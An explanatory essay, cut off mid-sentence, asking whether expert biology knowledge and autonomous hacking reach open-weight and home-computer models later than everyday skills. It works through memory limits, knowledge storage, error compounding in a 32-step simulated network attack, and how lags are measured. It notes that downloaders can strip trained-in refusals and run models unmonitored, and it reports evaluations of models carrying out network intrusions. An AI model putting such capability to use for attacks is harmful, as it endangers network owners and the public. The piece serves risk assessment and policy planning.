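# Whether dangerous biology knowledge and autonomous hacking reach small AI models late

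## Small, open and frontier models, and how a lag between them is measured

Large language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models and run them on their own servers. New abilities tend to appear in these models first. Some months later, a model that anyone can download reaches the same test scores, and later still, so does one that runs on a single home computer.

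Most of these abilities are useful or at least harmless, but two could do serious damage if misused: expert knowledge of dangerous biology, and hacking that a model carries out over many steps without human help. Do they reach downloadable models, and then home computers, as fast as an everyday skill such as writing a short script? A slower spread would give governments, hospitals and software companies more time to prepare. At the same speed, they would have only months, because the precautions that AI companies take on their own servers don't protect against a copy running on someone else's.

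### Open does not mean small

Writers on this subject often merge the gap between closed and open-weight models, which concerns who controls a model, with the gap between large and small models, which concerns the hardware needed to run it.

A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes in reply to a given text. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and sells access through its own service. It also controls the training process and the infrastructure, as Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* explains. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Publishing the parameters alone does not make a model open source in the strict sense, because the Open Source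 Initiative's definition also requires a data recipe. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, counted in its September 2026 survey came with one, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. It can be open or closed, though closed models have on average held the lead since 2023.

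Kimi K3 shows why the two gaps need separate names. The Beijing company Moonshot AI published the model's weights on 27 July 2026, as Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported the next day. Anyone can download it, but it has 2.8 trillion parameters, and hardly anyone owns a machine that could run it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, is also open-weight, but it has about 22 billion parameters and fits on one gaming graphics card.

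Both are mixture-of-experts models, which have two parameter counts, total and active. In an ordinary ("dense") network, every parameter helps process every token (a word or a piece of one). A mixture-of-experts network divides much of itself into blocks, called experts, and a routing component picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 routed experts at a time, according to Yicai. The active parameters are those used for a given token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card that accompanies the weights, lists 104 billion of them, under 4% of the total. OpenAI gives 3.6 billion for gpt-oss-20b.

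The active count largely sets how much arithmetic each token takes, and so how fast and cheaply the model runs. The total count sets how much memory the model needs, because all the experts must be loaded in case the next token uses them. What a person can run at home therefore depends first on the total count.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, worked out in August 2025 what one consumer graphics card can hold. It assumed weights at about 4 bits each, which in practice comes to 0.54 bytes per parameter. To this it added roughly 6.6 gibibytes (GiB, a unit slightly larger than the gigabyte) for the model's cache of the text it has already processed, and 2 GiB for the supporting software:

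memory needed ≈ 0.54 bytes × total parameters + 6.6 GiB + 2 GiB

A small model is one that runs on a single consumer graphics card, which in 2025 meant about 40 billion parameters or fewer. An Nvidia RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory (about 22.4 GiB), enough for about 27 billion parameters. The newer RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, enough for about 40 billion. The figures below apply the same 0.54 bytes per parameter to three open-weight models.

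| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | about 1,500 GB |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | about 360 GB |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22 billion | 3.6 billion | about 12 GB |

The estimate for Kimi K3 is close to the size of the published files, which Tom's Hardware puts at about 1,560 GB. Storing them alone would take nearly fifty RTX 5090 cards. Mozilla's configuration for serving the model lists 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that data centres use, and the makers of vLLM, a common program for running models, call for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Counting only active parameters would be misleading for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes its computing needs in use as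 relatively modest, because only 37 billion parameters are active. That number would make it a small model, but its total parameter count is more than sixteen times the limit for one.

The 40-billion line is a convention. Epoch AI notes that people can run somewhat larger models by moving part of the weights out of the card's memory, though the models then run more slowly. Long tasks lower the limit. Epoch AI's calculation allows for about 8,000 tokens of text, while reasoning models (those that write out long chains of intermediate steps) can average 20,000 tokens per answer. The cache then grows to about 15 GiB, and by the same calculation the RTX 5090 has room for only about 25 billion parameters, unless the user also shrinks the cache. This limit matters for hacking, where a single attempt may run for hours.

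Open-weight models that run on less hardware trail the best closed model by more, according to Mozilla figures reported by Tom's Hardware. At the start of September 2026, the best open-weight model of any size was three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests. The best open-weight model that fits on one server was 10 points behind, and the best that fits on one graphics chip was 23 points behind. Headlines about open models "catching up" nearly always refer to the three-point gap.

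Closed models mostly can't be compared by size. Epoch AI's table of frontier models gives a parameter count only for GPT-4, which it puts at 1.8 trillion. Closed models also come in small versions, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, but its size is unpublished too. So comparing a closed frontier model with a model on a home computer mixes the gap between large and small models with the gap between closed and open ones, and no one outside the companies can say exactly how much of the difference is due to size.

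### Reading a lag from two series of scores

A lag is the time between the first frontier model to reach a score and the first open-weight model, or the first small model, to reach that same score. To read one off, an analyst needs two dated series of results on the same test. Take an invented test with a maximum of 100 points:

| Month | Best closed model so far | Best open-weight model so far |
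|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | 20 |
| May | 55 | 20 |
| August | 55 | 41 |
| September | 70 | 41 |
| December | 70 | 57 |

The lag between closed and open-weight models can be measured by choosing a score and counting the months between the first closed model to reach it and the first open-weight model to reach it. For example, a closed model first reached 40 points in January, and an open-weight model first did so in August, with 41, so the lag at 40 points is seven months. At 55 points the dates are May and December, so the lag is again seven months. At 57 points the lag is three months. No closed model reached 57 until September, when the best score jumped from 55 to 70, and the open-weight model got there in December. Raising the chosen score by two points cuts the measured lag by more than half because the frontier advances in jumps. A lag measured at a single score is therefore weak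 evidence, and careful analysts average over many scores or many days.

The lag at 70 points cannot be measured yet. In December, the table supports only "three months or more". The data show how long ago the closed frontier stood where open-weight models stand today. But a hospital's security team would want to know how long open-weight models will take to reach today's frontier, and that can only be extrapolated from earlier lags.

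In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published in December 2026, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or exceeded an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights became public (Raschka, 2026). DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 175. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, although its score had not changed. The lag keeps growing until the next open-weight release, so a launch-day lag is about the smallest figure one can quote, and a reader comparing two claims should check which day each refers to.

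### First success or equal reliability

Long tasks also make a lag harder to measure, because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose several models each try the same break-in ten times. A closed model first succeeds in May, only once, and a better closed model succeeds six times in September. An open-weight model first succeeds in December, also once, and reaches six successes the following August. The lag is seven months to a first success and eleven months to equal reliability. With different numbers, the lag to a first success could be the longer one, and the definition of a lag doesn't specify which to use.

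A real case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model tries to carry out a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The two models are level if the bar is a first success, but only Mythos Preview clears a bar of success at least half the time. With only ten attempts each, two equally reliable models would finish at least this far apart by chance in about a quarter of such comparisons.

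The number of attempts also affects when a first success is recorded. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a model that succeeds one time in twenty, that is about 40% with ten attempts and over 99% with a hundred. A laboratory that runs ten attempts will therefore often miss a success that a laboratory running a hundred would record, and their measured lags will differ by the time until the next model arrives.

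The right measure, first success or reliable success, depends on what happens to the attacker after a failure. An attacker who can try a thousand targets with little effort for each needs only one success, while one who gets a single chance before the defenders notice needs reliability. The institutes that measure "time horizons" avoid the problem by fixing the success rate in advance and reporting the length of task, in human working time, that a model finishes 50% or 80% of the time. First successes matter, but they are the most favourable measure of an open-weight model's abilities. The security company Irregular found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of its multi-stage attack scenarios, some months after closed models had, but still attributed the remaining gap to the frontier mainly to reliability and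 efficiency.

### The gap between open-weight and closed models on general tests

Epoch AI publishes the most careful running estimate of how far open models trail closed ones. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

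Epoch AI's "not significantly better" test allows for uncertainty in the index scores. Epoch AI recomputed the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and treated an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This is a generous rule. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

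Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *open weights vs closed weights models*, found an average gap of three months and about 7 points from January 2023 to October 2025. The later estimate is four months, but the safer reading is that the gap has stayed about the same size. The choice of matching rule alone can change the estimate by two months, and the earlier figure averages almost three years while the later one averages five months. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months by fitting trends to the time horizons that the research group METR publishes, and the flagship releases Raschka examined were mostly two to six months behind at launch.

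Epoch AI gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, plausibly because their developers tune them more to public ones. Closed companies also do not always release their best models, so the true frontier may be ahead of the models outsiders can test.

A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, set score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between a closed model crossing each threshold and an open-weight model crossing it. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 crossed them 4.3 months later, in January 2025. Across about 110 such measurements, open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and roughly 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The gap had been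 smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 and had grown since.

A doubling of the lag is a large effect, but the figure of 8 to 10 months from private tests is uncertain for several reasons. To keep their questions secret, the people who run these tests often use open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and hosting faults can lower the scores. Some of the tests are only partly private, and on two of them the exposure favoured closed models. Many of the older scores came from the developers themselves. An AI model also made the first judgement on which measurements to accept, though the researchers reviewed its decisions and overruled some. Most of these problems would exaggerate the private gap. However, public and private benchmarks showed much the same trend over time, as one would expect if both measured something real. Four months is probably near the low end of the lag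 in general ability, and the lag on unfamiliar work is probably longer, perhaps by several months.

There is no reason to expect the same lag for every ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes a test of following IKEA furniture assembly from photographs, in which open-weight models trailed by about seven months. For small models, Epoch AI's 2025 analysis found a general lag of 6 to 12 months. All these figures are averages over skills not regarded as dangerous, and they serve as a baseline for judging whether biology and hacking abilities spread faster or slower.

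### Misuse-relevant abilities and frontier-only safeguards

In biology, the abilities that matter for misuse are expert knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, which means working out why an experiment failed and what to change. A model can recall facts from its own parameters or look them up if it has a search tool. Troubleshooting requires more than these facts, because much of what experienced laboratory workers know is never written down.

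The three hacking abilities are finding flaws in software, writing exploits and running a whole attack. An exploit is working code that uses a flaw to take control of the target. Running a whole attack means chaining many steps across a network, keeping track of what has already worked and recovering when something fails. This is the clearest example of a long-horizon task, one with many dependent steps, and it is where the choice between first success and equal reliability as the measure makes the most difference. Finding a flaw or writing one exploit can be a fairly short task, closer to ordinary programming.

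The lag on these abilities matters because the main defences against misuse work only on closed frontier models. A company that runs a closed model can filter dangerous requests and answers, monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, ban users, and restrict its most dangerous abilities to customers it has vetted. These frontier-only safeguards depend on every request passing through the developer's servers. Once a developer publishes the weights, users can strip out the refusals it trained into the model, pass copies on and run them where no one monitors them, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes. The developer cannot take back a release, and AISI speaks of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

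The preparation window is the time defenders have between an ability's first appearance in a safeguarded model and its arrival in an open-weight or small one. They can use it to repair software, screen orders for dangerous biological material or train staff. The window may be shorter than the lag between first appearances if outsiders learn of the ability only after the frontier model has had it for some time.

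The two gaps should be treated separately because a model's size also affects whether anyone can monitor its use. Few people can run Kimi K3 themselves, so most will use it through a hosting company, which could watch for misuse if it chose to. This is a weak barrier, because each host decides for itself whether to monitor, and anyone with the money to rent a large server and the skill to set it up can do without a host. A model the size of gpt-oss-20b can run on a personal computer, with no host to watch for misuse.

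## The case that deep knowledge and long operations reach small models late

There are two reasons to expect small models, which can run on a personal computer, to lack dangerous abilities long after they have caught up on everyday tasks. Expertise depends on a great many facts, and a small model has few parameters in which to store them. A long hacking operation depends on getting dozens of steps right, and even a low error rate on each step makes the whole operation likely to fail.

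In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, argues that developers can pack reasoning skill into ever smaller models but cannot do the same with facts. The case for long operations rests on Irregular's view that Kimi K3's remaining gap is due more to reliability than to basic security knowledge. The two claims are compatible, because Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters leave plenty of room for facts. Neither claim settles whether these abilities will reach models on home computers late, because most of Li's questions concern places, institutions and computer scientists, and Irregular was assessing a very large model.

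### How much a model can store

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. If a university was founded between 1500 and 2025, identifying the year takes about nine bits, because nine yes-or-no choices distinguish 512 possibilities. Li calls such facts incompressible because a model can't infer them from anything else it has learned, so it has to store them. Grammar and arithmetic are more compressible because one general rule covers many cases.

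Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people to find out how many bits a parameter can hold. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The researchers generated these facts at random, so they could calculate how much information a model must have stored to answer as accurately as it did. Well-trained models of every size and design they tried stored about 2 bits per parameter.

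In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings of bits, which contain no patterns to learn, so the models could only get them right by storing them. They measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. On ordinary text, the models memorised until they were full and then shifted towards general patterns. None of the models had more than 1.5 billion parameters, so applying either finding to current models is an extrapolation. This uncertainty matters little when comparing the capacities of two models, because the figure cancels out of the ratio.

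At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 20 billion parameters and Kimi K3 could hold at most:

20 billion × 2 bits = 40 billion bits = 5 gigabytes

2.8 trillion × 2 bits = 5.6 trillion bits = 700 gigabytes

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the smaller model has a capacity of 9 gigabytes and the larger one 1,260 gigabytes. At either estimate the larger model has 140 times the capacity, and both models need some of their capacity for language and general skills.

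The 4-bit storage that helps the small model fit on a home graphics card may leave it even less room for knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a trained model lost no knowledge when compressed to 8 bits per parameter, but compressing it to 4 bits cut its capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. At that rate, 20 billion parameters hold less than 2 gigabytes. This is probably a worst case, because the researchers had filled their models to the limit before compressing them, and a model with room to spare should lose less.

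A mixture-of-experts design doesn't get around the storage limit. Allen-Zhu and Li tested one that used only 8.8% of its parameters at a time, and its capacity was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary network with the same total. The facts must therefore be spread over all the experts. The total number of parameters determines both how much a model can store and whether it fits on a home graphics card.

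### Why rare facts go missing first

To store a fact, a model needs enough training examples of it as well as enough capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times, in varied wording. At 100 times, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) had already found a similar pattern, with word-for-word memorisation increasing with both a model's size and how often a passage appeared in the training data.

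Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put size and rarity into one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from fields with millions of publications to subjects with fewer than 50. An automated system then checked whether each reference existed and whether its details were right. For the 16 models with an ordinary dense design, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, they fitted:

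quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The constants α, β and γ are fitted. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality.

Smith and colleagues suggest that a network has to represent more concepts than it has separate directions for, so the concepts overlap and interfere with one another. On this account, repeating a fact strengthens its signal, adding parameters reduces the interference, and the model recalls the fact if the signal stands out. The data fit this explanation but would also fit others.

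In the middle of the curve, where it is nearly straight, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 0.22 to 0.24 to the quality score in three of the four model families. A tenfold increase in the literature on a topic added about 0.08. By this estimate, cutting the literature on a topic to a thousandth lowers a model's accuracy about as much as cutting its parameters to a tenth.

The fact itself also has to be common, not just its subject. Li compared questions about the names of places and institutions with questions about when they were founded or opened. For the most prominent places and institutions, models got 73% of the names right but only 47% of the years, presumably because most texts that mention a famous bridge leave out its opening date. If the same holds in biology, a model could know a lot about a well-known disease and still lack details that only a few specialist papers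 report.

### Recall scores by model size

Smaller models do worse on tests of factual recall. SimpleQA is a set of about four thousand short factual questions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, without internet access, gpt-oss-20b answered 6.7% correctly and gpt-oss-120b, which has about five times as many parameters, answered 16.8%. The closed model o4-mini reached 23.4%. gpt-oss-20b seldom declined to answer and gave a wrong answer 91% of the time. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* (2025) gives an example of this kind of error. Asked which instrument the jazz singer Svante Thuresson played before he concentrated on singing, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma correctly answered drums, while the 4-billion version gave a plausible but wrong answer, saxophone.

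A model can store a fact and still answer a question about it wrongly, however. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage separately in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by giving a model the Wikipedia passage that leads up to a fact and checking whether it could supply the fact. Among Gemma 3 models, the share of 2,150 facts that the model neither stored nor could work out fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95–98% of the facts.

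Li's test covers the widest range of sizes. It has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, and Li fitted scores against size for 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points. Among 100 open-weight models published between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a given size rose by about 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Over a similar period, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions that depends heavily on reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month at a given size.

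If that pattern holds, small models won't catch up on rare facts just because time passes. Moving from a card that holds 27 billion parameters to one that holds 40 billion adds less than 3 points on Li's scale. A 40-billion-parameter model would still be about 25 points behind one with 1.6 trillion, a gap of about nine such upgrades. For such facts, the lag between large and small models would depend on the memory in consumer hardware and be much longer than the 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI measured for small models in general. This wouldn't affect the lag between closed and open-weight models, since a developer can publish the weights of a model of any size.

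Li's results call for caution because, as he has acknowledged, an AI agent did most of the work in about four days and nobody reviewed it before publication. Lawrence Chan and Ben Sturgeon (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the code scored small models more generously than the paper described. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from nearly 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, and Li agreed that the method cannot reliably size closed models. He has since removed 89 ambiguous questions and changed the scoring, and the figures above come from the revised version. The finding that recall does not improve over time held up in every check Chan and Sturgeon tried. They found Li's evidence that total parameters predict recall better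 than active ones less convincing, partly because the active counts in the sample span a narrow range.

The direction of the effect is well supported, but the slope of 16 points per tenfold increase in size may be too high for facts in general. Li sorted questions into tiers by whether a series of increasingly large models could answer them, and dropped those that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. This favours questions on which size helps. Scores on SimpleQA, which was not built this way, also follow size closely, but only ten models had published scores that Li could use.

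Model size matters less for knowledge that textbooks repeat. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested models on 3,076 multiple-choice medical questions. With step-by-step reasoning switched off in both, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 beat the 9-billion version by only 4.3 points. The format probably helped the smaller model, since Calderon and colleagues found that models can often pick out an answer that they cannot produce unprompted. The larger Qwen is also a mixture-of-experts model with only 3 billion active parameters, so the two models differ in more than size. Still, the storage argument applies to expert biology only to the extent that such knowledge is rare, and the biology tests can help check this.

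### Why errors add up over a long operation

AISI's "The Last Ones" is an attack with 32 steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one failure ends the attempt, its chance of finishing is p³². At 0.95 per step the model finishes 19% of the time, and at 0.99 it finishes 72% of the time. On a task with five steps, the same two models would succeed 77% and 95% of the time. The more reliable model is therefore almost four times as likely to finish the long attack, even though the two perform similarly on the short task.

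The same calculation can be reversed to get per-step success rates from overall ones. Claude Mythos Preview's six successes in ten attempts correspond to about 98.4% per step, and GPT-5.5's three in ten to about 96.3%, so a difference of about two percentage points per step is enough to double the overall success rate.

Real models can notice a mistake and try again, which changes the result a great deal. Suppose a model notices a share r of its failed steps and gets one more try at each, with the same chance of success. The probability of getting through a step rises to p + (1 − p) × r × p, and the chance of completing all 32 steps becomes:

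| Share of failed steps noticed and retried | 0.95 per step | 0.99 per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 72% |
| Half | 43% | 85% |
| Four in five | 68% | 94% |
| All | 92% | over 99% |

A model that catches four in five of its errors can make five times as many as a model that catches none and still do nearly as well. Small models would therefore need error correction at least as much as accuracy for long operations.

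The formula overestimates the weaker model's chances by treating each retry as independent. A model that has misunderstood a problem will probably misunderstand it again, and some mistakes, such as alerting the defenders, make a retry impossible. However, real operations often offer several routes to the same goal, so a failed step doesn't necessarily end the operation.

The evidence on error correction is mixed. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight and closed models from 2025 on hacking challenges that require finding a hidden piece of text. The models solved easy and medium challenges quickly but failed those that needed long planning. They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, and rarely debugged their work or changed strategy. That puts them near the top row of the table. But the sample included closed models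 such as GPT-5.2, so the result shows that recovering from errors was hard for models in general at the time, and is weak evidence about small ones in particular.

Later in 2026 Irregular found that Kimi K3 recovered from failed approaches and kept track of an attack more consistently than GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight model it had tested. GLM-5.2 often got through the early stages of an attack scenario but never completed one. That progress was quick, and it shows that the case is weaker for long operations than for deep knowledge. Parameter count limits how much knowledge a model can store, but no comparable law ties reliability per step to size. A small gain in reliability can also end a lag abruptly. A small model that improved from 95% to 98% reliability per step, with no error correction, would go from finishing the 32 steps one time in five to finishing them half the time. Compounding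 errors are a good reason to expect long operations to arrive after short ones, but they don't determine how much later.

### Why short scripts spread sooner

A short script, such as one that renames a folder of files, avoids both obstacles. It has few steps, and the patterns it needs are so common in public code that even a small model will have trained on them many times. The user can also run it at once to see whether it works. A model that writes a working script 60% of the time will produce at least one working script in five independent attempts about 99% of the time, so a user who can test each attempt will hardly notice the difference between that model and a better one. A reader cannot check an obscure fact that quickly, and an intruder in a network may learn of a mistake only much later.

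Results over time fit this picture. Chan and Sturgeon point out that recall of rare facts stayed flat at a given model size from 2023 to April 2026, while scores rose, often dramatically, on tests of procedure such as HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

Routine skills also seem to level off as models grow. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models of different sizes, without special training, on seven sets of multiple-choice decision tasks. Accuracy rose from 49% at 0.8 billion parameters to 77% at 4 billion, then only to 82% at 9 billion and 87% at 27 billion. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model slightly outscored the 27-billion Qwen, so at that point how the developer trained the model mattered as much as its size.

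These tasks are not programming, and the contrast with knowledge is less clear than the case implies. The same work trained 4-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen for decision tasks and gave them six multiple-choice tests that depend heavily on knowledge. The smaller model averaged 83% and the larger one 90%, with gaps on individual tests ranging from zero to 15 points. Here too, the multiple-choice format may hide some gaps in what the smaller model can recall unaided.

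### Search tools and unused room

The case that knowledge stays out of small models assumes that they have to store it themselves. A model with a search tool can look facts up, and OpenAI notes in its model card that browsing tends to reduce false answers. The user doesn't have to be online either, because a home computer's disk can hold a far larger library than 20 billion parameters can. Calderon and colleagues reply that built-in knowledge still matters for speed and for combining facts across subjects. A model must also know enough to search for the right thing and to judge what it finds. Unwritten laboratory know-how does not support the storage argument, because large models cannot memorise what nobody has written down either.

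Allen-Zhu and Li's own results suggest another reply, that models don't use all their storage capacity. By their estimate, English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a 7-billion-parameter model could store in full. Existing models of that size fall well short, and the quality of the training text may be one reason. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, a model's capacity for useful facts it had seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special label reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

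Small models also store some of the knowledge they seem to lack, but fail to recall it. Calderon and colleagues found that models in the Gemma family had stored but could not recall up to 40% of facts when they answered directly, and up to 33% even when they reasoned first. Better post-training might make some of those facts recallable without adding parameters.

Most important for misuse, a small model with limited total knowledge could still know a lot about one subject. A developer could train it on far more text from that field and leave out unrelated facts, such as the founding dates of bridges. Li's data show how strongly the mix of training text can affect what a model retains. Some little-cited researchers in computer systems went unrecognised by every model, while at least 43% of models recognised each machine-learning researcher in the sample. Li attributes the difference to the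 many blogs, podcasts and social media posts about machine learning. The lack of progress on rare facts since 2023 was observed in general-purpose models, whose developers had little reason to use capacity on obscure facts. It doesn't show that a developer who wanted a small model with deep knowledge of one field would fail to build it.

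## The case that every dangerous capability arrives within months

Small models have kept catching up on most tests, even though they can store less knowledge and are less reliable at each step of a task. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a top gaming graphics card, which then cost less than $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. If biology and hacking follow the same pattern, in about a year a home computer will be able to do whatever the best closed model can do today.

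### How Epoch AI measured the lag

Epoch AI compared the best model of any kind at each date with the best open-weight model that would fit on the leading consumer graphics card of the time. For each of four measures, it fitted a straight line to each group's scores by release date and averaged the distance between the two lines in months.

| Measure | What it covers | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
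| GPQA Diamond | hard science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | exam questions across many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a composite of several tests | 6.3 months |
| LMArena | users' preferences between models' answers | 12.4 months |

The table contains less independent evidence than it seems to, because the Artificial Analysis index at that time included both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. It effectively shows that small models trailed by about seven months on exam-style tests and by about a year in users' judgement. The gap in users' judgement was shrinking, as small models' LMArena ratings rose by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models.

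Individual dates in Epoch AI's data roughly agree with the fitted lines. On GPQA Diamond, closed models first passed 50% in June 2024 and 70% in December 2024. Models small enough to run on the best consumer graphics card of the time passed those scores six and seven months later, respectively. The gap at 40% was 13 months, though it may have been shorter because some small models have no published score.

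Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The larger gap on LMArena, where users write their own questions, is consistent with that warning. Compression adds a little more lag. Epoch AI's size limits assume weights stored at 4 bits, but most of its small-model scores came from Artificial Analysis, which tests full-precision copies on servers. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, estimates that 4-bit storage lowers scores by 1 to 3 index points, or about a month of frontier progress at most. But Epoch AI also left out models that overflow the card's memory, and says that counting them would shorten the lag modestly.

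Epoch AI does not seem to have repeated the measurement in 2026, and the newest short analyses in its *Data Insights* do not update it. The nearest substitute is the Hugging Face article, which looked for the best open-weight model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro, a machine that had 128 gigabytes of memory throughout. In October 2025 that model scored 33 on the Artificial Analysis index. By late April 2026 Qwen3.6 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, scored 46 and took up only 15 gigabytes, so it would fit on a home graphics card. Small models were clearly still improving fast, but the article gives no frontier scores from which to calculate a lag.

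Epoch AI names three causes for the short lag. Developers of open-weight models have increased their computing power about as fast as closed companies have. They also train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a method called distillation. Finally, better graphics cards have allowed people to run larger models at home.

### Why a constant lag still delivers every fixed level

A person who wants to cause harm only needs a model that is good enough for the task, even if better ones exist. Suppose a task needs a score of 60 on some test. Frontier models reach 60 in January and 90 by December, when the first small model reaches 60. The small model is then 30 points behind the frontier but as dangerous as the frontier model was in January.

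In symbols, let F(t) be the best frontier score at time t. If small models trail by a constant d months, their best score is

S(t) = F(t − d)

If the frontier passes a dangerous level L at time T, small models pass it at T + d, even if the frontier keeps its lead forever. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) applies this reasoning to the consumer-card result and draws the policy conclusion that frontier capabilities are "likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year". *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a set of slides by Thompson, the director of the MIT FutureTech research group, contrasts two futures. If only big models have advanced abilities, the priority is to stop people stealing the models. If small models have them too, both poorer countries and cybercriminals get better tools.

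The argument holds even if the lag isn't constant, because small models that took three years to reach level L would still reach it. It fails only if their scores level off below L. Li's results on rare facts suggest such a ceiling for biology tasks that depend on facts the model cannot look up, but no one has shown one for long hacking operations.

The other assumption is that L stays fixed. In hacking it may not, because defenders can also use frontier models to find and repair flaws. A level of skill that would have been enough to break into most company networks in January might be enough for fewer by December. The level needed for a biological attack probably moves more slowly, since vaccines and screening take longer to improve than software does. So a fixed level is a safer assumption for biology than for hacking, but a ceiling on small models is also more plausible for biology.

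### Projecting the trend to an ordinary laptop

The threshold argument can also supply dates. In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, published in June 2026, Pateder applied it to Claude Fable 5, a closed Anthropic model. He drew lines on the Artificial Analysis index for the frontier, the best open-weight models and the best models that an average laptop could run. He estimated that the laptop line would reach Fable 5's level by 2029.

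The calculation behind any such forecast is simple:

years to wait = (target score − current laptop score) ÷ points gained per year

A laptop model that is 20 points short and gains 8 points a year will close the gap in two and a half years. At 12 points a year it will take 20 months, and at 6 points a year it will take 40. The date therefore depends heavily on the slope, and extrapolating from recent scores can be badly wrong. In the Hugging Face article's figures, the best laptop model scored 10 in May 2024 and 16 in October 2024, and nothing better had appeared by March 2025. Someone who extended that line would have predicted a score of about 24 for May 2026. The actual score was 47, mostly because of two jumps, in August 2025 and April 2026. The article's own projection of about 75 by May 2027 is no safer, because it assumes that scores will keep doubling every 10.7 months.

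Pateder's other assumptions pull in both directions:

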